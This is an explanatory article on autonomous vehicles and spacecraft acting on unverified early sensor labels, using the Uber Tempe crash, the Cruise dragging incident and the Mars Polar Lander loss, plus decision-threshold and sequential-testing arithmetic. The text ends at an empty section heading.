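# Acting on early sensor classifications before verification in autonomous systems with irreversible actions

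## Early classifications and actions that cannot be undone

Autonomous systems classify what their sensors detect and then act on the classification. A driverless car labels a shape ahead as a pedestrian and brakes. A spacecraft labels a jolt in its legs as touchdown and cuts its engines. An air-defence battery labels a radar return as a missile and launches an interceptor. The first label often rests on little evidence because the system assigns it while the event is still unfolding. More evidence usually follows, sometimes within a fraction of a second, and it may contradict the label, but by then the system may already have taken an action that cannot be undone.

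### From sensor to actuator

Suppose a car cuts in sharply ahead of an automated vehicle. A camera, or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), records the scene at its next exposure or sweep. Detection software picks out a region of the data that might be an object, and a classifier gives it a label such as car, cyclist or plastic bag. Tracking software links the object to earlier detections and keeps a tracking history of its past positions and speeds. Prediction software uses this history to estimate where the object will go next, and the planner chooses a response. The drive-by-wire system, the electronic link between the computer and the car's controls, passes the command to the actuators, in this case the brakes. *COLA* (2023) traces the same example through a camera-based system and defines reaction time as the time from the event to the driving decision.

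*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports timings for these stages on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle took 522 milliseconds (ms) on average to reach a decision: 91 ms to prepare the raw data, 31 ms to work out its own position, 281 ms for perception and 119 ms for planning. Moving data between software modules took about 369 ms of the total. The paper also gives 1,037 ms as the 99th percentile, but that figure is the sum of the four stages' separate 99th percentiles, so a complete pass that slow is probably rarer than one in a hundred.

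Sensing and braking add to the computing time. The vehicle's lidar completed ten sweeps a second, so an event that begins just after the beam has passed can wait up to 100 ms for its first reading. *4C* (Liu, Liu and Shi, 2021) lists delays of 120 to 362 ms between a braking command and its execution in five commercial vehicles. Adding these delays to the average computing time gives roughly 0.64 to 0.98 seconds from event to braking, in which a car at 40 mph covers 11 to 18 metres. This total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it combines figures from different vehicles. Estimates of the computing time also vary a great deal. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (Karjol and Alawneh, 2026) allows 170 ms for perception and decision together, a figure taken from the literature rather than measured.

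Delays of this size already impair driving. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed a driving model's commands in simulation. The model's driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with one second. With the one-second delay, it succeeded on fewer than 1% of the routes. The longer delays also meant fewer decisions per second, so late commands were not the only cause of the lower scores. The chain uses most of the available time, which leaves little for checking a label.

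### The basic terms

An early classification, or first label, is the label a system first gives to an event or object while evidence is still arriving. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem, in which a system receives measurements one after another and must name the class before a deadline. Waiting tends to improve the answer but has its own drawbacks. Verification is a check of the label against evidence that was not used to produce it, such as later readings, another sensor or a person's judgment. Running the same camera frame through the same classifier twice is therefore not verification, even if the second result has a high confidence score.

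An irreversible action is one whose main effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost once it has begun. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which deals with software agents (programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files), uses a similar test, that either no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. It also notes that an agent can always roll back its beliefs but can only partly roll back its changes to the outside world. This distinction is just as useful for physical machines. A car that brakes for a pedestrian can easily relabel the pedestrian as a shadow in the next frame, but it cannot undo the emergency stop. Research on early classification treated each classification as final until *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) allowed a system to revoke it.

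The commitment point is the last moment at which a person or system can still call an action off. The takeoff speed V1 is an example from aviation law. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines it as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as applying the brakes, to stop the aeroplane within the calculated distance. The Flight Safety Foundation says that regulators and accident investigators in several countries wrongly describe V1 as the "takeoff decision speed". The pilot must already be acting by V1, so the decision has to come earlier. Likewise, if a machine's "stop" command takes 200 ms to reach the actuator, the computer must issue it at least 200 ms before the commitment point.

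An action also has a deadline for starting, which may differ from the commitment point. For emergency braking, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) calls this deadline the Time-to-Brake threshold, the last moment at which braking can still avoid the crash. A system can keep checking its label until this deadline, or until the commitment point if it can still abort the action after starting it.

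A premature action is an irreversible action based on a label that has not yet met the system's verification requirement, even if the label turns out to be correct. The definition applies only to systems that have such a requirement. If an airbag's design requires only one crash signal, firing after one signal is not premature, even if the design should require more.

### What accident statistics leave out

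An air-defence battery might launch on a single radar's track even though its rules require a second radar to confirm any track before launch. The track could be an airliner, which the interceptor would destroy, a stray echo, in which case the interceptor would hit nothing, or a missile, which the interceptor would stop. In all three cases the battery would have the same kind of evidence and break the same rule, and at launch it could not tell which case it was in.

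The three launches leave very different records. Investigators will spend years on the launch at the airliner. The launch at an echo wastes an expensive weapon, and somebody will probably ask why, but no accident database will list it. The launch at the missile counts as a success, so nobody has much reason to ask whether the second radar had reported.

Accident statistics include only actions that caused harm, so they leave out actions taken on unchecked labels that turned out to be correct. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system takes 1,000 actions before verification, that 950 of the labels are right, and that one in ten of the wrong ones leads to harm. The accident record then contains five cases, while 45 harmless errors and 950 correct guesses go unrecorded or count in the system's favour. If the surroundings change, for instance because more civil aircraft use the area,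 and only 700 labels in 1,000 are right, accidents rise from five to 30 even though the system behaves exactly as before. An analyst with only the accident record would look for a new fault, but knowing how often the system acted before verification could have revealed the danger beforehand.

Acting on an early classification before verifying it produces both correct guesses and disasters. The correct guesses are usually far more numerous, so they provide most of the information about how common the practice is. In a single event, it is reasonable to say that a correct action needs no correction, and sometimes acting without the check is the better choice.

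### False alarms, misses and rare events

A system that detects dangerous events can raise a false alarm by classifying a harmless event as dangerous, or miss a dangerous event by classifying it as harmless. Signal detection theory is the standard account of how these two errors are related, and *Beyond detection rate* sets out its simplest form, in which every reading falls on a single scale of evidence. Dangerous events tend to produce higher readings than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, and a reading in the overlap could come from either. The designer picks a criterion on the scale, and the system raises an alarm for any reading above it. Raising the criterion removes some false alarms but adds some misses, and lowering it does the opposite, so the designer needs better evidence to reduce both.

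Designers adjust an airbag's firing threshold to the circumstances. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, a page from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a front airbag typically fires for an unbelted occupant when the crash is equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 mph. For a belted occupant, the threshold is about 16 mph, because the belt is likely to protect well enough at lower speeds.

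When the dangerous event is rare, even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms. Take an event that is present in 1 of every 100,000 checks, and a sensor that catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. In ten million checks there are 100 real events, of which the sensor catches 99. The remaining 9,999,900 checks produce about 10,000 false alarms. The posterior probability of the event, meaning its probability after the evidence so far has been taken into account, is therefore

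99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098

A single alarm is right about 1% of the time. The "99%" is how often the sensor responds when the event is present, not how often the event is present when the sensor responds. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives this as the reason doctors do not screen whole populations for rare diseases, and reports that the Welsh police had the same problem when they used facial-recognition software on camera footage from across Cardiff during the 2017 Champions League final.

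Frequent checks produce more false alarms. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check produces one every 100 seconds on average, if the errors are independent. Passengers would not accept a car that made an emergency stop each time.

A stricter criterion reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous events. For a single alarm to be right about half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. If the readings for harmless and dangerous events follow bell curves of equal width, moving the criterion that far raises the share of missed events from 1% to about 12%. A second alarm from a sensor of the same quality would raise the probability that the event is dangerous from 1% to about 91%, provided that the two sensors err independently. That condition is hard to meet, and a second reading takes time.

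### When the harm arrives before the proof

An alarm can raise the estimated probability of a threat almost a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%, and still leave it low. Whether 1% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how much harm waiting would do. In some systems, waiting means that the action comes too late to be useful.

Side airbags are the clearest case. Mueller explains that the bag typically has to deploy within the first 10 to 20 ms of the crash because there is so little space between the occupant and the door. A lidar with ten sweeps a second will usually not complete another sweep in that time. A person is slower still, taking 700 to 750 ms to brake after perceiving a hazard, according to Karjol and Alawneh. Any checking therefore has to take place within a few milliseconds of sensor data, or in the design of the trigger before the car is sold.

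Emergency braking leaves a little more time for verification. Karjol and Alawneh simulated a car travelling at about 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle, with uncertain speed, tyre grip, mass and road slope, and a commanded deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. To keep the risk of a collision to 1%, the car had to start braking 111.1 metres away. If it started at 79.2 metres, its average stopping distance, the risk was about 47%. The car covers the difference between those distances in just over one second. If the stationary vehicle comes into view at 130 metres, the car has about 0.63 seconds before it reaches the 111.1-metre point. With the average delay that He and Shi measured, the first decision takes 0.52 seconds of that, which leaves time for at most one more lidar sweep. The car would have somewhat longer if it braked harder, and less time on a wet road.

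### Degrees of irreversibility

Few actions are perfectly reversible or perfectly irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts software agents' actions into five classes by what recovery is possible. It warns that an action that can later be compensated for may still do serious harm in the meantime, so severity has to be judged separately. Replacing a fired airbag, for example, costs little next to a life, but the US road-safety regulator estimates, in figures cited by Mueller, that frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. More than 80% of them were unbelted or improperly restrained. The inflating airbags killed them during real crashes, so the deaths were not simply the result of sensors reporting a crash that had not happened.

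Whether an action can be undone depends on its timing as well as its type. A car can release its brakes a moment after applying them, but if the lorry behind has already hit it, releasing them does not undo the collision. An airbag cannot be stopped once its inflator fires, and it must then be replaced. A lander can safely cut its engines on the ground, but cutting them high above the surface destroys the spacecraft unless they can restart in time.

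## How a first label becomes an action: Tempe, San Francisco and Mars

Three failures show how a system can act on an early label. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, most probably because its computer cut the engines before touchdown. Both cars recorded their sensor data and decisions, so investigators could time each step to a fraction of a second. The lander sent nothing back during its descent, so the account of its loss depends on tests and inference.

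### Tempe: a label that kept changing

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at about 39 mph hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the SUV with an experimental driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave the woman and the paths it predicted for her.

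The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it used the label to help assign the object a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and tracking history. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history from before the change.

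| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
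| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The woman was walking from left to right across the car's path. The software needed at least two positions for the same object to measure her sideways movement, and each time it changed her label, it was left with only one. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to record more positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

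The NTSB identified three causes for the wrong predictions: the software lost the history of her movement, never labelled her as a pedestrian, and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Even without that goal, the software might have predicted the right path if it had steadily labelled her as a pedestrian, because it could have projected her observed movement forward. A steady bicycle label might not have been enough, since the software assigned even a bicycle with a full history the goal of following its lane.

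These errors used up nearly all the time in which the car could have stopped. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. By a rough calculation, a car at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so braking had to start about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the system classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would travel along the next lane.

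### Action suppression

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the planned braking for one second, a pause Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and work out another path, and it gave the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms from the experimental system might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

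The software was designed to treat a situation as an emergency when preventing a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than the limits allowed. The one-second pause therefore began only after the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if braking within the limits could now prevent the collision. If a real obstacle stayed in the car's path, preventing the collision this way was almost impossible because the car was now closer. The software then sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, since it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

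In Tempe, the operator had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, about a second before impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

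The pause contributed less to the harm than the changing labels did. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that braking within Uber's limits 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The reduction would have been small largely because Uber limited how fast braking could build up. If it could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 22 to 24 mph. Either reduction could have mattered to the woman, but the car could have stopped before hitting her only if it had responded earlier.

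The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, since a system under development will raise false alarms, but it objected to combining the pause with the rule against braking to soften a crash. The pause was also badly timed. The car had about 3.5 seconds between the first detection and the last chance to stop, during which it could have checked the label or slowed a little while the label was still changing. Uber placed the check after that period, when every tenth of a second of delay raised the impact speed.

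The car already had a separate check, Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. According to both companies, the two sets of radars would probably have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it does show that hard braking can prevent a collision even when the car has no room to stop.

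The situation was also foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they had encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained its operators to expect this.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with a redesigned system. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point. Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The car could brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and its braking could build up at 20 metres per second cubed instead of 5. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and added a rule for which system's braking command took priority.

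Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and would have started braking more than four seconds before that time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had already studied. The new version also contained many changes, including some not listed here, so the simulation cannot show how much the retained history contributed.

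Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. It was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe car had been allowed to drive at 45 mph. Lower speeds leave more time to brake gently, so the result is weak evidence about whether the original worry was justified on faster roads.

### San Francisco: one label and no second look

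Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of its crash. A filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, includes a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis. The analysis follows a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to the robotaxi. The Nissan carried her forward and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi's software had tracked and labelled her correctly until the Nissan struck her, but did so only intermittently afterwards. A quarter of a second before contact, it detected that something occupied the space ahead and sent steering and braking commands, but the robotaxi still hit her at 18.6 mph.

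The car's collision detection system then had to classify the impact as front, rear, left or right, and this label helped determine what the car did next. The system located the impact using tracking data from the moments just before it. The lidars that supplied this data could detect only the raised leg of the pedestrian, who was lying close to the front of the car. Her leg pointed up and out towards the next lane, and the system recorded a side impact.

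After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place, but its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact and moved off again at 1.83 seconds, a halt half as long as one sweep of a lidar that makes ten sweeps a second. It then travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

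The car made this movement partly because its map had the edge of its lane wrong. It was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over. Exponent named the side-impact label as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor, and Cruise said in a blog post that it had found the same in its own analysis. The intermittent pedestrian label did not affect the choice of response, because the system treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a possible person. The car moved even though its software had already accounted for the possibility that it had hit someone.

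Several pieces of evidence contradicted the side-impact label or should at least have cast doubt on it. Times in the table are measured from first contact.

| Seconds | Evidence | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Something occupies the space directly ahead | Steers and brakes |
| 0 to 8.8 | The left side camera shows the pedestrian's feet and lower legs | Detects the legs briefly, without labelling or tracking them |
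| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes | Continues to brake |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement and triggers traction control | Keeps moving |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned out of step with the others | Enters a degraded state and stops at 8.8 seconds |

The first of these is the strongest evidence, because the software braked for something directly ahead and then, a quarter of a second later, recorded a collision at the side. It had both pieces of information when it chose its response. The evidence from the wheels is more ambiguous, because a kerb or debris might also trigger the anti-lock brakes. The car eventually stopped only because the software treated the wheel slip as a malfunction, and the software never identified a person under the car.

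### Exponent's account and Koopman's criticism

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, drew harsher conclusions from the same documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He argues that the car had enough time to avoid her, and cites Exponent's calculation that a braking request 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision.

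That calculation alone does not prove his point. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment, so a car that reacted only to her landing would have had to recognise her and request braking instantly, but the driving system He and Shi timed took about half a second on average to reach a decision.

Koopman's argument is stronger for the events before the pedestrian landed. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision between them. The software checked both paths for conflicts with its own route but not with each other. It would have had about two seconds before Exponent's deadline to brake in response to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the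 robotaxi's collision with her may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to that impact. The redacted passages may explain the discrepancy.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived, so nobody would have had reason to examine the decision if the Nissan had missed her. He argues that the acceleration conflicted with a California rule requiring drivers to slow for pedestrians in crosswalks, and that it left less time to react to a surprise.

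Exponent and Koopman largely agree about the dragging. Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman adds that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff before it moved. The staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps. Waiting a few seconds would therefore have brought in people with relevant evidence, although they might have misinterpreted it or taken too long. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

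Koopman warns readers to assume that both reports in the filing show Cruise in the best possible light, because Cruise wanted to regain regulators' trust. His paper contains no new measurements but is useful for how it connects the published ones. For example, he notes that Exponent called the final stop immediate, although the car took three seconds to stop from a low speed.

### The recall

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and recalled the software a week later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving system and describes a defect that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. This could happen when the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The remedy was a software update, and Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October if it had been running the update. The report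 does not explain how the update works. The update may check the impact label against later evidence or simply keep the car still after more kinds of collision.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Because the estimate covers only those collisions, regulators cannot learn from it how often a Cruise car had pulled over on a wrong or unchecked impact label without hurting anyone.

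The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was already investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise gave it 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The recall dealt with what the car did after a collision, so it did not resolve Koopman's questions about how the car had driven beforehand.

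### Mars Polar Lander: a brief signal stored as a landing

Mars Polar Lander was to descend on its engines and shut them off when sensors indicated that its legs had touched the ground. NASA lost contact with it during the landing in December 1999. The lack of data from the descent resulted from how the mission had been planned. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a report by a special review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, discusses this among the project and programme decisions.

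The board could not identify one failure with certainty. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists failures the board considered plausible, including premature engine shutdown, a loss of control, and surface conditions beyond what the lander could handle. Spaceflight Now quoted Thomas Young, chairman of a second group, the Mars Independent Assessment Team, as saying that the most probable cause was a false signal produced when the legs deployed during descent.

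On this account, the legs swung out while the lander was high above the surface, and the jolt made the sensors signal a landing. The computer could not distinguish this signal from a real touchdown. It shut down the engines about 130 feet (40 metres) above the ground, and the lander hit the surface at roughly 50 mph. The legs had deployed well before the engines stopped, so the computer must have stored the false signal and acted on it later. By then the jolt was over, and new readings from the legs would have shown no contact with the ground.

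The reported figures imply that the lander fell for only about two seconds after the engines stopped. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so an object dropped from rest at 40 metres would land at about 38 mph. To hit the ground at 50 mph, the lander must still have been descending at about 30 mph at shutdown. Little could have been done in the time left, so the shutdown command itself was the commitment point.

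The evidence for this sequence is good but indirect. Tests supported the explanation, and an early shutdown is almost certain if the lander reached the engine-powered part of its descent, but nobody can confirm that it did. The design was faulty either way, because a lander that stores a false touchdown signal will cut its engines early if it survives long enough to use the signal. The software could have avoided this by discarding all leg-sensor readings from before the final approach. Checking fresh readings just before the shutdown would have given further protection.

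### The three faults compared

The Tempe software discarded measurements of the woman's successive positions, which remained accurate whether it called her a vehicle or a bicycle. The lander's computer on Mars most probably kept a false conclusion, "touchdown", after the brief signal that led to it had gone. A general rule to keep more history would therefore have helped in Tempe but not on Mars. A safer design would keep the measurements and work out the label again as new measurements arrive.

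Cruise's software had useful measurements from before and after the impact, but it based the collision label on tracking data from a single moment, when the sensors had a poor view. Nothing in the published parts of Exponent's analysis suggests that later evidence could change the label. The label was still wrong when the car eventually stopped, which it did for a different reason.

Uber's system had an explicit verification step before hard braking, and in Tempe that step held back braking that was needed. As far as the published analysis shows, the Cruise car had no such step, so its pullover was not premature in the strict sense, even though the car acted on a wrong label that nothing had checked. An audit that looked only for breaches of verification rules would have missed the pullover.

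The systems also differed in what they could safely do while a label was in doubt. The Cruise car could have stayed where it was, though this would have blocked a lane for a few seconds or minutes. The lander could have kept its engines running until its sensors signalled contact again. The Uber car had no equally safe way to wait, because at 44 mph it covered about 20 metres every second. It could still have started slowing down while the label was changing.

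## When to act and when to wait for more evidence

Whether a system should act on an uncertain classification or wait depends on how probable the event is, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how quickly the harm from waiting grows. A short calculation shows how these quantities combine.

### Acting now or not at all

Suppose first that the system must choose at once between acting and doing nothing. Let p be the posterior probability that the event is real, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless event and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real one. Correct choices cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

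(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the system should act when the probability of a real event is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%, and even an alarm for a very rare event can be worth acting on.

Suppose an event has a 70% probability of being real, a wrong action causes a loss of 100, and a miss causes a loss of 60. The system should act because 70% exceeds the threshold of 100/160, or 62.5%. Acting has an expected loss of 30, compared with 42 for doing nothing.

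### One more reading

Now suppose the system can wait for one more reading, and waiting adds a loss of 5. The reading is right 90% of the time, whether the event is real or harmless, and its errors are independent of the earlier evidence. Out of 100 such events, 70 are real and 30 are harmless. The reading confirms the label for 63 of the real events and, wrongly, for three of the harmless ones. It contradicts the label for the other 34 events, seven of which are real.

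The probability of a real event is 63/66, about 95%, after a confirming reading and 7/34, about 21%, after a contrary one, so the system should act only after a confirming reading. Over the 100 events, it acts wrongly three times and misses seven real events, for a total loss of 3 × 100 + 7 × 60 = 720, or 7.2 per event. The delay adds 5 per event, bringing the loss to 12.2, well below the 30 for acting at once.

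If the system can undo the action for 10, it has a third choice, which is to act now and reverse if the next reading contradicts the label. It ends up making the same ten mistakes as before. It pays for 34 reversals instead of 100 delays, so its expected loss is 7.2 + 3.4 = 10.6, slightly less than waiting. The ranking changes as delay becomes dearer:

| Cost of delay | Act now, no reversal | Wait for the reading | Act now, reverse if contradicted |
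|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 30 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 30 | 32.2 | 10.6 |

Waiting gives the smallest loss while the loss from delay is below 3.4. Above that, acting and then reversing the action gives a smaller loss, provided the action can actually be reversed. If it can't, waiting remains the better choice until the loss from delay reaches 22.8, after which the system should act on the label it has.

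The figure of 10.6 holds only if a wrong action does no harm before the system reverses it. If each wrong action did 6 units of damage before reversal, waiting would again lead to slightly lower losses.

Engineers will rarely know the losses this precisely, but errors in these estimates affect the case for waiting less than the choice between acting and doing nothing. If the loss from a miss is 40 instead of 60, the threshold for acting rises to about 71%, and a system that must choose immediately should do nothing, with an expected loss of 28. Waiting would reduce the expected loss to 10.8. Assuming a constant loss from delay is a bigger problem. When a car approaches an obstacle, the first tenth of a second of delay may matter very little, but a later one may determine whether the car can stop. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe began when delay had already become dangerous. Once the deadline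 for acting has passed, every real event is a miss, whatever the next reading shows.

If the delay penalty is 5 and the action can't be reversed, the system should wait for one more reading when the probability that the event is real is between about 23% and 89%. It should dismiss the event below that range and act above it. The range narrows as the penalty rises and disappears when the penalty reaches 30.

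A rule that looks only one reading ahead can stop too soon. At a probability of 95%, one contrary reading would lower the probability to 68%, which is still above the threshold for acting. The rule therefore gives that reading no value, because it could not change the decision. Two contrary readings in a row, however, would lower the probability to 19%, which is low enough to change it. Taking one reading, and a second if the first is contrary, has a lower expected loss than acting at once if each reading adds less than about 3 to the loss.

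### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, a general method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Manufacturers were the first to use it, for quality control. After each reading, or frame, the system calculates how many times more probable that reading would be if the event were real than if it were harmless. It adds the natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats, to a running total. A positive reading from the 90% sensor has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and adds about 2.2 nats, while a negative reading subtracts the same amount.

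The test has two thresholds. The designer chooses a false-action rate α, the share of harmless events on which the system may act, and a miss rate β, the share of real events it may dismiss. The system then

- acts when the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α),
- dismisses the event when the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α)),
- takes another frame while the total lies between the two.

For a false-action rate of 0.0001 and a miss rate of 0.01, the thresholds are about +9.2 and −4.6 nats. Suppose each frame of a real event adds 0.8 nats on average, roughly as much as a yes-or-no reading that is right four times in five. The average number of frames needed is then

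(0.99 × 9.2 − 0.01 × 4.6) / 0.8 ≈ 11

The true figure is slightly higher, because the last frame usually takes the total a little past the threshold. A sensor with ten frames a second would need about 1.1 seconds. In the earlier example of a stationary vehicle coming into view at 130 metres, the car had only 0.63 seconds before it had to brake.

A designer who needs the system to act sooner can accept more false actions. Each tenfold reduction in the false-action rate adds 2.3 nats to the upper threshold, or about three frames, so relaxing the rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 would cut the average wait from 11 frames to between five and six. These rates apply to one test of one event, and the probability that the event is real also depends on its base rate. If its prior probability were 1 in 100,000, 9.2 nats of evidence would raise it to only about 9%.

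Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, if the readings are independent and come from the same distribution. When the readings follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a fixed number of frames needs 23 to reach the same error rates. The sequential test is faster on average because it settles clear cases early, but an ambiguous event can take many more than 11 frames.

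### Frames that repeat the same error

Successive frames from one camera are seldom independent. Glare that makes a shadow look like a person in one frame will probably do so in the next. If errors in successive frames have correlation r, and the correlation fades as frames get further apart in time, each extra frame adds only (1 − r) / (1 + r) as much evidence as an independent one. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 32 frames to match the 11 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9 it takes about 200, or 20 seconds at ten frames a second. A faster camera helps less than its frame rate suggests, because frames taken closer together are usually more strongly correlated.

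Some errors persist from frame to frame, such as those caused by a mark on the lens. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of 0.1, however far apart the frames are, then no number of frames can supply more evidence than ten independent ones. Ten independent frames supply 8 nats on average, less than the 9.2 the test requires, so many real events would never reach the upper threshold.

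Software that wrongly treats frames with correlated errors as independent stops collecting evidence on time, but with far less evidence than it has counted. In the extreme case, every frame repeats the same error. The running total then keeps moving in whichever direction the first frame sent it, and the system acts on about 26% of harmless events instead of 0.01%. Checking the two thresholds would not reveal the problem, because both are correct for the error rates the designer chose. Engineers have to measure the correlation in recorded data before they can trust the count.

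### The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

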